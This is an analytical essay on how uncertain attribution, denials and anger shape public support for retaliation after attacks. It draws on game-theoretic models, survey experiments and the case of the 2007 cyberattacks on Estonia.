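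Denials may have a related effect. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) found that American military cadets were more likely to escalate after deniable attacks, but at a lower intensity. But deniability differs from doubt, because a state can deny an attack that everyone knows it carried out.

### How one aggressive suspect protects the others

The certainty threshold also affects how many attacks occur, because potential attackers can anticipate it. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) model this as a game between one defender and several potential attackers. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack, and it decides whether to take it. The defender sees some evidence, which may be misleading, and decides whom to punish, if anyone.

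The defender can make three kinds of mistake, all of which have happened:

- False alarm: In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack.
- Detection failure: The Stuxnet worm disrupted centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility for more than a year, while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, bad engineering or domestic sabotage.
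- Misidentification: In 1998 the US Department of Defense first attributed intrusions into its networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

The public can also mistake an error for an attack. Georgia Tech mentions a supposed cyberattack on a Florida water plant that was widely reported as a major incident but turned out to be an employee's error.

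In the model, the defender strikes a suspect if the benefit, y, is greater than the probability that the suspect is innocent. This is the threshold formula again, with B equal to y and C equal to 1 − y. But the defender has no intelligence report that supplies p, so it has to work out p from the evidence and from how often each suspect is likely to attack.

In a simplified example, countries X and Y are the only suspects and are equally likely to attack. Investigators find a type of code that appears in 60% of Y's attacks but only 20% of X's. The probability that Y is guilty is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. If X becomes three times as likely to attack, that probability falls to 0.6 / (0.6 + 3 × 0.2), or 50%. A defender that retaliates only when it is at least 60% sure would have punished Y before but won't now. The increased suspicion of X makes attacking safer for Y, which gives Y a reason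 to attack more often.

Baliga and colleagues show that this works in both directions. When Y attacks more often, X becomes less suspect and therefore bolder too. The attacks don't escalate without limit, because suspicion depends on how often each country attacks relative to the others. If every country doubled its attacks, each would be at least as suspect as before and would face just as much retaliation.

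They use this to criticise the 2018 US National Defense Strategy, which focused on China and Russia. Other countries can hide behind those two, and attacks by these other countries make China and Russia less suspect. Public opinion could make the problem worse if people blame familiar enemies, as Schulzke expects, and give allies the benefit of the doubt more often than rivals, as Jardine, Porter and Shandler found. A country on good terms with the United States would therefore risk less by attacking than its record alone would suggest, if a rival that could plausibly be blamed was also active at the time.

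### When better evidence weakens deterrence

In the working version of the same paper, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) give two numerical examples in which better evidence encourages attackers rather than deterring them.

The first case has a single potential attacker and a defender with a 50% threshold for retaliation. The attacker would gain a third as much from an attack as it would lose from retaliation, so it benefits from attacking if doing so adds less than a one-in-three chance of retaliation. An alarm goes off after three quarters of attacks, and also on a quarter of the occasions when nothing has happened.

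The attacker ends up attacking at one opportunity in four. Out of 400 opportunities, the 100 attacks produce 75 alarms and the 300 opportunities without an attack produce 75 false alarms, so when an alarm sounds there is a 50% chance that the attacker is guilty. At 50%, the defender is just willing to retaliate and does so after two thirds of the alarms.

The defender now acquires a forensic tool that provides conclusive proof of guilt in a quarter of all attacks, each of which would previously have caused an ordinary alarm. At the old rate of attack, 25 attacks would produce proof and 50 would produce ordinary alarms, alongside 75 false alarms. The chance of guilt after an ordinary alarm would then be 40%, which is below the defender's threshold.

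If the defender stopped responding to ordinary alarms, the attacker would face retaliation only when there was proof. The chance of that is one in four, so the attacker would gain by attacking. The better evidence therefore leads the attacker to strike more often, until the rate of attack has risen from 25% to 33% of opportunities. At that rate, an ordinary alarm again means a 50% chance of guilt.

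In the model's example, a defender that never acted without proof would face an attack at every opportunity. The same could happen to a government whose voters would support retaliation only after a confession or an intercepted order, if potential attackers knew that most attacks would leave neither. The model doesn't include the passage of time, so it doesn't directly describe a government that waits for months.

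The second example has two potential attackers and a defender that must be 75% sure who attacked before it retaliates. At first the defender misses a third of the first attacker's attacks. It then learns to detect them, but they look just like the second attacker's. Evidence that used to prove the second attacker guilty now implies only about a 38% chance of guilt, so the defender stops retaliating on it. The second attacker then strikes more often, which weakens the evidence against the first attacker too. Eventually both attack whenever they can and the defender never retaliates. Detecting an attack without being able to tell who did it can therefore be worse for deterrence than missing it.

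These are constructed examples, and most improvements that investigators would want do help. In the model, reducing false alarms always reduces attacks, and so does detecting more attacks whose perpetrators the defender can also identify. The perverse results also require attackers to know how good the defender's evidence is, so a defender that improves its methods secretly can only gain.

Milder retaliation has a similar drawback. Baliga and colleagues find that giving the defender a weaker weapon can encourage attacks, because a defender that is unsure of the culprit will be tempted to use it instead of a stronger one. A stronger weapon always improves deterrence in their model, although they acknowledge that the model leaves out some dangers, such as making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal. This supports Jardine and Porter's conclusion that a cautious public limits the damage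 after an attack, but that an attacker has less to fear if it expects caution.

A government can do better by committing in advance to a retaliation policy. The best policy is harsher only in some cases, and may call for less retaliation when the evidence is especially ambiguous. It sometimes requires the government to strike when it would prefer not to, which may be hard for an elected government because voters will judge the strike by the evidence they have at the time.

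### Invented attacks and real ones

A survey respondent who reads that officials are 70% certain of the culprit can judge the accusation more easily than a citizen can after a real attack. Governments seldom publish a percentage, so citizens must estimate a probability from a phrase or a flat assertion and then decide how far they trust the accuser. If people discount what their government tells them, a 60% threshold for supporting retaliation in a survey could correspond to a much higher official figure in practice.

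Real doubt may also be about what kind of attacker is responsible. Americans are more likely to support retaliation for a cyberattack by a state or a terrorist organisation than for one by unaffiliated individuals, according to a study by Leal and Musgrave that Sukin and Hedgecock cite. When investigators can't yet say whether a state or unaffiliated individuals carried out an attack, the public knows B and C no better than it knows p.

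Evidence from a real case is mixed. After the SolarWinds hack, politicians of both parties called for retaliation, but a survey reported in The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* found the public highly sceptical of the idea. The article contrasts this with experiments using hypothetical physical attacks, in which Americans readily support retaliation. But scholars generally regard hacks like SolarWinds as intelligence gathering, which states tolerate from one another, so the scepticism may have had little to do with doubt about the culprit.

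Most of these experiments used American respondents, who live in a country that can strike almost any suspect. Political Violence at a Glance's *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks* reports that even minor attacks lead to demands for retaliation in several countries, so the desire to hit back isn't uniquely American. But how certain people must be before they support retaliation could be very different elsewhere. If the culprit is likely to respond with overwhelming force, punishing it may have no net benefit, however certain people are of its guilt. Estonians in 2007, for example, could have been sure that Russia was responsible and still have opposed retaliation.

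None of these thresholds applies to approval of the government. In *The limits of cyberattacks in eroding political trust*, Matzkin, Shandler and Canetti ran experiments in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel that measured trust in government, which is closer to approval but not the same.

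## Denial, anger and why targets and onlookers disagree

Two publics that require the same certainty before supporting retaliation can still disagree about it if one is surer of the culprit. This happens after real attacks, even among allies who have seen much the same evidence. A suspect's denial gives people a reason to doubt. Anger reduces doubt, because angry people want somebody to blame and tend to feel certain that they have found the right culprit. People in the attacked country are usually angrier than onlookers, so they tend to be surer who did it.

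### The tanker attacks of June 2019

On 13 June 2019, explosions damaged two oil tankers in the Gulf of Oman, the Norwegian *Front Altair* and the Japanese *Kokuka Courageous*. The same day, the United States accused Iran of attacking them with limpet mines, and Iran denied it, according to DW's *Tanker attacks in the Gulf* (2019). Iran was the obvious suspect because it had threatened to close the nearby Strait of Hormuz in response to American restrictions on its oil exports, and four other ships had reported explosions in the area a month earlier.

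The American government published a grainy video that it said showed an Iranian patrol boat removing an unexploded mine from the Japanese tanker Kokuka Courageous. HuffPost reported that Donald Trump called this proof that "Iran did do it", while Japan and Germany asked for more concrete evidence. In reactions collected by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), the German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, said the video was not enough for a final assessment. The president of the company that owned the tanker doubted that there had been a mine at all, because his crew had reported a flying object.

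Pischedda and colleagues use the case to illustrate a puzzle about attacks meant to force a concession. The attacker needs its victim to know who is making the demand, but it also wants enough doubt about its responsibility to avoid punishment.

Targets and onlookers may disagree because the victim has secret evidence it can't show to others. Pischedda and colleagues doubt that this explains the tanker dispute, since the Trump administration was working hard to persuade two close allies. Governments may also accuse their enemies and protect their friends. After the destruction of Ukraine's Kakhovka dam in 2023, only Syria and Belarus, both allies of Russia, blamed Ukraine. But Ukraine's four main aid providers (the United States, Germany, Britain and France) did not blame Russia, so alliances can't fully explain the disagreement.

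After the tanker attacks, some onlookers blamed Iran, while one possible target had doubts. Saudi Arabia, Israel and Britain joined the United States in blaming Iran within days, according to Axios' *U.S. doubles down as more nations point fingers at Iran* (2019). Neither tanker was American, but Pischedda and colleagues count the United States as the target because they think Iran was trying to coerce Washington. Japan could also claim to be a target, and it was one of the doubters.

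Germany's doubts were also short-lived. DW's *Germany* (2019) reports that on 18 June, a day after the European Union said the video was not enough, Chancellor Angela Merkel said there was "strong evidence" against Iran. She called for a peaceful solution at the same press conference, so doubt about the culprit was not the only reason for Germany's hesitation about force.

The countries involved differed in their interests, in the intelligence they had and in how much they trusted Trump, and their governments may not have said what they believed. Experiments can hold most of these factors constant.

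### What a denial changes

Three survey experiments tested whether a denial still works when strong public evidence points to the attacker, making the attack a nominally covert action. Americans read a fictional news report in which foreign warships attacked American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sank two. Half then read that the suspected country had claimed responsibility, and the other half read that it had denied involvement. The *Appendix to Denying the Obvious* gives the full results.

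The researchers asked people how strongly they favoured four responses: public condemnation, sanctions, air strikes, and war with an invasion. They combined the answers into a 0-to-100 index of support for escalation. The table shows how much lower the index was after a denial than after a claim.

| Suspect | Evidence | Respondents | Drop after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Independent observers said the ships looked Iranian | 954 | 13.7 points |
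| Qatar | Independent observers said the ships looked Qatari | 477 | 20.4 points |
| Iran | Eyewitnesses, satellite images, foreign intelligence and independent reporting | 492 | 3.0 points |

The first two drops are statistically significant. The 3.0-point drop falls just short of the usual threshold for significance, but it grows to 4.2 points and becomes significant when the researchers control for age, sex, party and other demographic traits.

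The 13.7-point drop is a change on an index, not the share of Americans who changed their minds. People's scores in the larger Iran experiment had a standard deviation of about 24 points, so the drop was more than half the typical spread between people. That is a large effect for a sentence or two in a news report. Support for air strikes fell by 22% and support for war by 19%, relative to their levels after a claim. The drop was about the same on an index that gave more weight to the harsher responses.

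However, these experiments compared denial with confession and did not include a suspect that stayed silent. A confession removes nearly all doubt and may also make people angrier, so some of the 13.7 points could come from the confession increasing support for escalation rather than the denial reducing it. The results show that an attacker benefits from not confessing, but they do not show that denial works better than silence. The researchers expect silence and half-denials, such as Israel's habit of neither confirming nor denying, to have a weaker effect than a flat denial, but they did not test this.

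They did test three explanations for the drop:

- Doubt: some people believe the denial, or at least become less sure of the culprit, and don't want to punish the wrong country.
- Reputation: an open attack is a public dare, and a country that ignores it looks weak. A denial makes it easier to let the matter pass.
- Insult: people feel less humiliated by an attacker that hides its part than by one that boasts.

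The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. In the larger Iran experiment, doubt accounted for 32% of the drop, concern about reputation for 22% and insult for 10%. In the Qatar experiment, doubt accounted for 60% and reputation for 23%. People probably found Qatar's denial easier to believe because Qatar has much better relations with the United States than Iran does.

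These percentages are probably too high because the three feelings affect one another. Someone who doubts that Iran attacked, for example, has less reason to feel insulted by Iran. When the researchers allowed for this, the shares in the larger Iran experiment fell to 21%, 18% and 6%, which together explain less than half of the drop. In the Qatar experiment, doubt still accounted for 46%, and the effect of insult was too small to distinguish from zero.

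In the experiment with stronger evidence, respondents who read Iran's denial were still less certain of its guilt than those who read a confession, despite the eyewitnesses and satellite images. The researchers' estimates suggest that this doubt lowered support for escalation by about 4 to 5.5 points, more than the denial's total effect. The denial's other effects combined seem to have raised support slightly, perhaps because an obvious lie annoys people, but they were too small to distinguish from zero. Doubt can matter even when the evidence is this strong because people differ in how certain they need to be before they support escalation. A denial that lowers someone's estimate of Iran's guilt from 99% to 90% won't change their position if they require 60% certainty, but it may if they require 95%.

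The researchers found that denials did not consistently work better on people who distrusted their own government or the news, perhaps because these people distrusted Iran even more. Hawkish respondents did not consistently differ from the rest either.

### A denial that made no difference

In a similar experiment, a denial had no detectable effect on support for escalation. For *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond*, Pischedda and Cheon surveyed 854 Americans in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Respondents read about an invented explosion at a NATO base in Poland that was sending weapons to Ukraine. Vladimir Putin had warned of "unpredictable consequences" if the shipments continued. Intelligence agencies and independent analysts thought Russia was probably responsible but had not ruled out an accident.

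Russia claimed responsibility in one version and denied it in the other. Pischedda and Cheon found no significant difference between the two versions in support for an American air strike on a Russian base in Ukraine, or for going to war with Russian forces there.

The sample was large enough to detect an effect like the one in the larger Iran experiment, where Iran's denial made a difference of more than half a standard deviation. By a rough calculation, an experiment that splits 854 people into two groups would usually detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. It could still miss an effect as small as the one in the experiment with stronger evidence.

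The choice of responses does not explain the contrast either. Pischedda and Cheon asked only about air strikes and war, but Iran's denial reduced support for those two responses by a larger percentage than for any other.

The suspect's power is a better explanation. Russia can retaliate with nuclear weapons, and many people would oppose attacking its forces even if it confessed. If support for an attack is already low, a denial can't reduce it much further. Iran and Qatar are far weaker than the United States, so respondents could favor war with less fear of retaliation.

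Americans also had strong opinions about Russia in May 2022, and many probably gave its denials no weight. That would make the experiment resemble the one in which the evidence against Iran was overwhelming, except that here the certainty came from what people already believed. But the possibility of an accident should have made a denial more credible than in any of the tanker experiments, so it is surprising that denying responsibility apparently didn't help Russia.

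The explosion also took place in Poland. Americans are committed to defending NATO bases, but an attack on one there may feel less personal than the sinking of American ships. If a Russian confession did not insult Americans much, a denial could not make them feel much less insulted.

Pischedda and Cheon also asked whether the United States should meet Putin's demand and stop the weapons. Respondents were less willing to give in when Russia denied the attack. An attacker that won't admit what it has done may seem unwilling to risk a real fight, and its implied promise to stop may seem less trustworthy. The denial did not, however, increase respondents' desire to strike back.

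### How anger fills the gaps in the evidence

Psychologists have found that anger affects how people judge evidence as well as how they want to respond. Angry people feel more certain, look for someone to blame, examine new information less carefully and dismiss facts that don't fit their view. Frightened people, by contrast, feel less certain and study the evidence more closely. Pischedda and colleagues mention experiments in which gruesome photographs of a crime made mock jurors angry and more likely to convict the defendant.

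Their theory applies this to attacks that nobody claims. People in the target country are angrier than people elsewhere, so they are quicker to treat a plausible suspect as the culprit, while onlookers who know the same facts remain unsure. This would explain how an attacker can send its victim a clear message and still have plausible deniability with everyone else.

To test the theory, they surveyed 402 American adults in December 2019. Everyone read about a terrorist bombing that had caused hundreds of casualties and saw a photograph of a ruined building. Intelligence agencies and the media suspected the Sons of Freedom, an invented group that wanted foreign troops out of the equally invented country of Ruritania. The researchers varied two details:

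- whether the bombing took place in "your country" or "a foreign country"
- whether the Sons of Freedom claimed the attack or not

They then asked respondents who had done it and how confident they were. When nobody had claimed the bombing, 51% of those whose own country was the target were at least somewhat confident that the Sons of Freedom were responsible, compared with 34% when the target was another country. When the group had claimed the bombing, there was no significant difference. The theory predicts this, because anger should have little influence on whom people blame once a group has claimed an attack.

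Respondents also chose the word that best described their feelings. Among those whose country was the target, 33% chose anger, compared with 20% of the others. Mediation analysis attributed about a quarter of the 17-percentage-point gap in confident blame to anger. Something else must account for most of the rest. Pischedda and colleagues considered whether people pay more attention to an attack on their own country, but both groups took about the same time to complete the survey.

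Because the study varied two details, only about 100 people read each version. The margin of error on the 17-point gap is therefore roughly 13 points either way, so the real gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points. Pischedda and colleagues had chosen the sample size to have a good chance of detecting a 20-point gap. Small samples also tend to produce exaggerated estimates, because only the larger gaps reach statistical significance.

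Another weakness is that respondents reported their feelings at the end of the survey, after they had named a culprit. There was a good reason for this order, since describing an emotion tends to weaken its influence on judgement. But it means some people may have become angry because they had decided whom to blame.

Because the Sons of Freedom were invented, nobody could already have an opinion of them, so the 17-point gap can't come from old grudges. In a real crisis, most people have an opinion of the suspect, and it could easily matter more than whose country was attacked. An onlooker that already distrusts the suspect may be as certain as the target, which would help explain why Saudi Arabia blamed Iran so quickly in 2019. An onlooker on good terms with the suspect may need much more proof. The 17-point gap is best read as applying to cases where nobody has a history with the suspect.

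The measured effect may also be too small. Reading about a fictional bombing makes people much less angry than living through a real one, and only a third of participants whose country was the target chose anger. Pischedda and colleagues argue that the effect would be stronger after a real attack. That seems likely for people in the target country, but onlookers also get angry about real massacres, so the gap between the two groups may not grow as much.

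Anger also affects what people want to do once they have a culprit. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2021), Shandler, Gross and colleagues showed people in the United States, Britain and Israel television-style news reports of terrorist attacks on railways. Fatal cyberattacks produced as much support for military retaliation as fatal conventional attacks, while nonfatal cyberattacks produced much less. Anger, but not anxiety or a sense of threat, explained the link between seeing an attack and wanting to retaliate.

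The theory of Pischedda and colleagues applies only when people have a plausible suspect, because anger can't make them certain about someone they have never thought of. But Shandler and colleagues cite research suggesting that anger can increase the desire for punishment even when the attacker is unknown. Psychologists call this displaced aggression. It may lead people to support punishing unrelated offenders, or a group that resembles the one they imagine was responsible. The public might therefore be as eager to punish someone when no culprit is confirmed as when one is.

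### More escalation, but milder retaliation

Attackers can also make themselves harder to blame through the people and weapons they use. Sukin and Hedgecock tested this on 735 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. The cadets read about a cross-border attack on American forces in Somalia. The casualties were four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The attacker was either Iran's army, insurgents sponsored by Iran or insurgents with no known sponsor, and used either ordinary weapons or a cyberattack.

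Each cadet then chose one of eight responses, which ranged from doing nothing to a physical attack on a state. Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as escalation if it crossed a line that the attacker had not, for example by answering a cyberattack with physical force, or an attack by insurgents with a strike on the state behind them.

| Attack | Cadets who escalated | Cadets who chose a lesser response |
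|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 40.7% | 26.1% |
| Armed attack | 5.0% | 43.0% |
| By insurgents | 27.5% | 26.1% |
| By Iran's army | 13.5% | 51.2% |

Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers counted escalation. They treated a physical strike on Iran as escalation after a cyberattack, but as an equal response after an armed attack by Iran's army. Fewer responses therefore count as escalation when the attacker uses force more openly.

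Sukin and Hedgecock recognise the problem and compare the cadets' choices with random ones. For attacks by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, cadets choosing at random would have escalated 43% of the time after a cyberattack and 29% after an armed attack, a gap of 14 points. Of the actual cadets, 54% escalated after a cyberattack and 9% after an armed attack, a gap of 45 points. The counting rule therefore contributes to the result but can't account for most of it.

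Escalation in this sense does not mean a harsher response overall. In the version where Iran's own army attacked, 27% of cadets wanted a physical strike on Iran. In the version where insurgents sponsored by Iran attacked, only 7% did, although 71% thought the insurgents' ties to Iran were strong. Most cadets who read the insurgent version wanted to hit the insurgents.

Deniability protected the suspected sponsor much better than it protected the people who carried out the attack. A majority of the cadets preferred a military response in every version of the attack, but they were about ten percentage points more likely to want one against insurgents with no known sponsor than against Iran's army.

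It is less clear that the cadets spared Iran because they doubted its role. Insurgents had attacked American soldiers, so hitting the insurgents punished a guilty party whoever had sponsored them. The cadets' written explanations were mainly about proportion, deterrence and the danger of a larger war. One cadet wrote that "we cannot necessarily prove this" and that America would look wrong if it attacked Iran, but such comments were rare. Nobody in the scenario issued a denial, so these results don't contradict the tanker experiments, in which denials reduced support for escalation.

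Cadets are also more hawkish and nationalistic than civilians and more likely to be male and Republican, so the majorities for military action are probably larger than a national survey would find. But they study escalation, cyber operations and the choice of targets, and may soon have to make such decisions themselves, so they may take more care than an angry public to keep the response in proportion to the attack.

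*Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?* offers some evidence on civilians from experiments in three American surveys about invented attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors. Using proxies (armed groups that act on a state's behalf) had only a modest effect, and the responses were close to what the cadets chose. According to Sukin and Hedgecock, respondents blamed the sponsoring state less when it used a proxy, but they wanted forceful retaliation against the proxy as much as other respondents wanted it against the state.

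Sukin and Hedgecock also asked the 245 cadets who had read about insurgents with no known sponsor whether a state was behind them. More than half thought so, although the scenario contained almost no evidence of it, but they disagreed about which state. Iran was the most common guess, named by 44 cadets, or fewer than one in five of the 245. Another 29 named China, 20 named Russia and nine named Somalia itself. People who want somebody to blame can usually find a suspect, but they may not agree on one without a hint from officials or the news.

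### A united target with hesitant allies

These experiments did not measure rallies, but they show that an attacked public still reacts without proof of who was responsible. People in the target country are more willing than others to accept a plausible suspect, and a denial may make them less willing to give in to the suspect's demands. Still, only 51% blamed the Sons of Freedom, and many of them were only somewhat confident. A public would probably have to distrust the suspect already to be more united than that, as Americans did in September 2001.

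Allies are harder to convince, but a denial may not be the main reason. The paper on the tanker experiments predicts that denials will restrain onlookers too, since a country that would prefer to stay out can use the doubt as an excuse. It adds that reputation and insult are unlikely to matter much to a country that hasn't been attacked, unless it has promised to defend the victim.

If doubt is the only one of the three that affects onlookers, the researchers' figures suggest that a denial by Iran would lower onlookers' support for escalation by only three or four points on the index, compared with nearly 14 in the target country. By the same reasoning, a denial by Qatar would lower onlookers' support by nine to 12 points. These are rough guesses, because the researchers surveyed no onlookers and could not explain much of the drop. But they suggest that a hostile country's denial has little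 effect on its enemy's allies, who hesitate mainly because they are less angry and have less reason to fight. A suspect on good terms with those allies would gain much more from denying the attack.

The allies' hesitation matters more when the target is weak. The United States did not need German permission to strike Iran in 2019, although a strike would have hurt it diplomatically. After an attack on Saudi oil facilities that September, the political scientist Austin Carson argued that a harsh response without firm proof would look illegitimate and endanger allied support. Estonia could hardly punish Russia alone in 2007, when its leaders accused Russia but officials of other NATO members avoided doing so. When the target is a small country in that position, the attacker may escape almost unpunished even if the public is certain who did it and the government wants to act.

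## Public opinion after real attacks with no proven culprit

In 2007, Estonia was hit by a three-week series of cyberattacks. It accused Russia within days of the first one, but nobody has proved that the Russian state ordered them. Interviews for a European survey happened to be under way in Estonia at the time, and pollsters were tracking support for the parties, so the case offers a rare chance to see how a real public reacts when the culprit is unproven. However, the cyberattacks came in the middle of a much larger crisis, which makes their effect on opinion hard to isolate.

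### The Bronze Soldier

Soviet authorities erected the Bronze Soldier, a statue in Tallinn, Estonia's capital, to honour the troops who had entered the city in autumn 1944. Liik (2010) explains in *The "Bronze Year" of Estonia-Russia relations* that these troops were liberators in the Soviet view and occupiers in the Estonian one. About a quarter of Estonia's people were ethnic Russians, and many of them went to the statue to remember relatives who had died in the war. From about 2005 it also attracted small groups of pro-Soviet demonstrators.

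The government announced in January 2007 that it planned to move the statue. Workers began digging around it on 26 April, and two nights of riots followed in Tallinn, killing one person and injuring more than 153, according to Scribe's *From Bronze Soldier to Cyber Crimes*. The authorities responded by removing the statue at once.

Russia was openly hostile. A deputy prime minister had already urged Russians not to buy Estonian goods. Pro-Kremlin youth groups now besieged the Estonian embassy in Moscow, and Russia cut important rail links for supposed repairs. Liik calls the episode the worst international crisis since Estonia regained independence in 1991. Estonians therefore had plenty of reasons besides the cyberattacks to be angry with Russia.

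### Twenty-two days of cyberattacks

The cyberattacks began on 27 April, while the riots continued. The attackers mostly flooded websites with so many requests that the sites stopped working. According to Estonian World's *Turning around the 2007 cyber attack*, officials first noticed the problem when the government's press officer could not upload press releases, and they nearly dismissed it as a minor glitch. One of the first targets was the homepage of the Reform Party, which led the governing coalition.

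*2007 cyber attacks on Estonia*, by NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that works with the alliance, describes two waves of attacks. The first was uncoordinated and hit the websites of the president, parliament, police, political parties and news media. People on Russian-language forums shared the tools for it. The second began on 4 May, was much more sophisticated, and used large networks of hijacked computers to hit banks as well. The attacks peaked on 9 May, when Russia celebrates its victory over Nazi Germany, and stopped abruptly on 19 May.

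It is unclear how much ordinary Estonians suffered. They did nearly all their banking online, but van de Nes reports that the attacks disrupted the two major banks for only 45 to 90 minutes, and asks whether the attacks disturbed daily life much. NATO StratCom COE cites an estimate that the attacks cost billions of euros. That is implausible for a country whose economy produced about €16 billion that year, and it doesn't fit the "some disruption and economic cost" described in the same report's summary. Nobody is known to have died from the cyberattacks, so the public had less to be angry about than after a bombing.

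### An accusation that weakened with time

Estonia's foreign minister, Urmas Paet, accused Russia on 1 May, four days after the cyberattacks began, whereas NotPetya's victims in Britain waited almost eight months for an official accusation. Paet said that investigators had traced attacks to computers in Russian government agencies, including the president's administration. The same day he said that "the European Union is under attack, because Russia is attacking Estonia", according to Agence Europe's *Estonia wants EU to take 'strong' measures against Russia* (2007). He wanted the EU to postpone its summit with Russia, due on 18 May.

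The evidence was weaker than he made it sound. NATO StratCom COE thinks that the Russian government computers had most likely been hijacked, like many of the others involved, some as far away as Egypt and South America. Dmitry Peskov, then a spokesman for Vladimir Putin, made a similar point on 17 May, adding that internet addresses can be faked.

Estonia's accusations became more cautious over time. On 18 June President Toomas Hendrik Ilves told a German newspaper, "We do not know who was behind" the attacks. He still thought somebody had organised them, because they stopped at exactly midnight. Estonia's computer emergency team had told him that this was how long the attackers had paid for that day. The defence minister later admitted on television that he could not say for certain that the Kremlin had directed the attacks.

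Russia refused to help the Estonian investigation. In January 2008 a court fined Dmitri Galuškevitš, a Russian-Estonian student who remains the only person convicted. Van de Nes considers it unlikely that Galuškevitš carried out all the attacks alone. His conviction is weak evidence on whether a government was involved, since a state could have encouraged volunteers without giving them orders.

NATO helped Estonia without endorsing its accusation. On 23 May the alliance's spokesman, James Appathurai, said that such attacks were very hard to trace and that he could not speak about their origins. Two days later the secretary general, Jaap de Hoop Scheffer, called the attacks a security matter and said NATO had sent experts to Estonia.

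Pischedda and colleagues doubt that secret evidence explains why Estonia was surer than its allies, because NATO members share so much intelligence. Anger may well have contributed, as their theory predicts, but NATO's caution also fits the evidence Estonia had published. By June the Estonian president had come close to NATO's position, at least on who gave the orders.

### Party support after the riots

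Support for the governing Reform Party, led by Prime Minister Andrus Ansip, rose sharply that spring. The party won the parliamentary election in March with 27.8% of the vote, according to Refworld. *Populists coming back* (Tubalkain-Trell, 2008) reports that it had 45% in a TNS Emor poll in May.

| Date | Support for the Reform Party |
|---|---|
| March 2007 (election result) | 27.8% |
| May 2007 | 45% |
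| July 2007 | 43% |
| February 2008 | 35% |
| March 2008 | 30% |

The 17-point rise is larger than the 12 or 13 points of a typical American rally after an attack or threat. It also lasted a long time, with about 15 points left in July and seven in February. But the comparison is rough, because the American figure measures approval of a leader, while the 17 points are the difference between a party's election result and its later support in a poll. A party may also gain some support simply for having won an election.

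The cyberattacks may have had little to do with the rise, which Tubalkain-Trell attributes mainly to the party's actions during and after the riots. The election is still a reasonable baseline in one respect. The statue was already in the news in March, but Liik reports that fewer than 1% of voters said they had thought about it when choosing a party.

The events seem to have rallied ethnic Estonians to the government and other voters to the opposition. In July, 50% of ethnic Estonians but only 13% of other voters supported the governing Reform Party, according to The Baltic Times' *Reform Party retains lead in polls* (2007). The opposition Centre Party had the support of 7% of ethnic Estonians and 74% of other voters. It had always been popular with non-Estonians, but the pollster said that its support among them had grown markedly in recent months.

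The combined July figures, 43% for Reform and a fifth for the Centre Party, imply that about 81% of the people polled were ethnic Estonians. That is well above their share of the population, probably because many Russian speakers were not citizens and could not vote in parliamentary elections. The 43% therefore overstates the government's popularity among everyone who lived through the crisis. Tubalkain-Trell also gives the Centre Party only 7% after the riots, which appears to be the figure for ethnic Estonians alone, since the party had more than 70% support among the rest.

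NATO StratCom COE concluded that the cyberattacks did not significantly affect divisions between Estonia's language groups. This is consistent with the polls if the statue caused the split. Liik thinks many local Russians understood why Estonians disliked the statue but condemned the government for moving it without seriously trying to explain the decision to them.

Criticism of the government was also unwelcome among Estonians that spring. An editorial in RiTo, the journal of the Estonian parliament, complained that people who questioned the decision on the statue were called silly intellectuals or enemies of the state. This resembles the early silence of critics that Brody and Shapiro use to explain rallies. But the insults in Estonia were about the critics' views on the statue and had little to do with who the hackers were.

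### What a survey found during the attacks

Van de Nes tried to isolate the effect of the cyberattacks using the European Social Survey, a large academic survey that many countries run with the same questions. Its interviewers worked in Estonia from October 2006 to 21 May 2007 and asked people to rate their satisfaction with how the government was doing its job, on a scale from 0 (extremely dissatisfied) to 10 (extremely satisfied).

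The thesis uses a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden jump in satisfaction at the date of the event:

satisfaction = α + β × month + ρ × after + error

Here "after" is 1 for people interviewed from 27 April onwards and 0 for everyone else. The size of the jump is ρ, and the β term allows for a steady rise or fall over the months, such as one caused by an improving economy. The β term is useful because the European Commission (2007) found growing confidence in the economy across the EU that spring.

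Average satisfaction was 4.73 before the attacks and 5.76 afterwards. After allowance for the trend, the estimated jump was 0.665 points, with a standard error of 0.415. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 1.48, which includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant.

Van de Nes concludes that cyberattacks of this kind do not affect public support, but the data can't justify that conclusion because the interval also includes some large effects. Individual answers had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If they roughly followed a bell curve, an increase of 0.665 points would raise the share of people answering 6 or more from about 36% to 48%. That 12-percentage-point increase is as large as Roosevelt's after Pearl Harbor. At the top of the interval, the share would rise by about 27 percentage points, and at the bottom it would fall by two or three.

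The study was so small that it would usually have missed a typical rally. With a standard error of 0.415, it had a four-in-five chance of detecting a jump only if the true jump was at least about 1.16 points, which is about 21 percentage points by the same rough conversion.

This is because interviewers had nearly finished when the attacks began, having spoken to 1,466 people before 27 April and only 49 afterwards. When van de Nes used only interviews from March to May, which should make the two groups more comparable, the estimate was similar, at 0.583. But its standard error rose to 1.115, so the true effect could have been anything from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 2.8.

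The people interviewed later were also more likely to be citizens (91%, compared with 78% of those interviewed earlier), a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Non-citizens in Estonia are mostly Russian speakers, and ethnic minorities were less satisfied with the government even before the attacks. But the difference in citizenship probably explains only a little of the result. If non-citizens rated the government two points lower on average, having 13 percentage points fewer of them would raise the later group's average by about 0.26.

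The biggest problem, which more interviews would not have solved, is that the method assumes nothing else relevant changed at the cut-off date. The riots had begun the night before, and anyone who had experienced the first cyberattack had also seen the riots, the removal of the statue and Russia's angry response.

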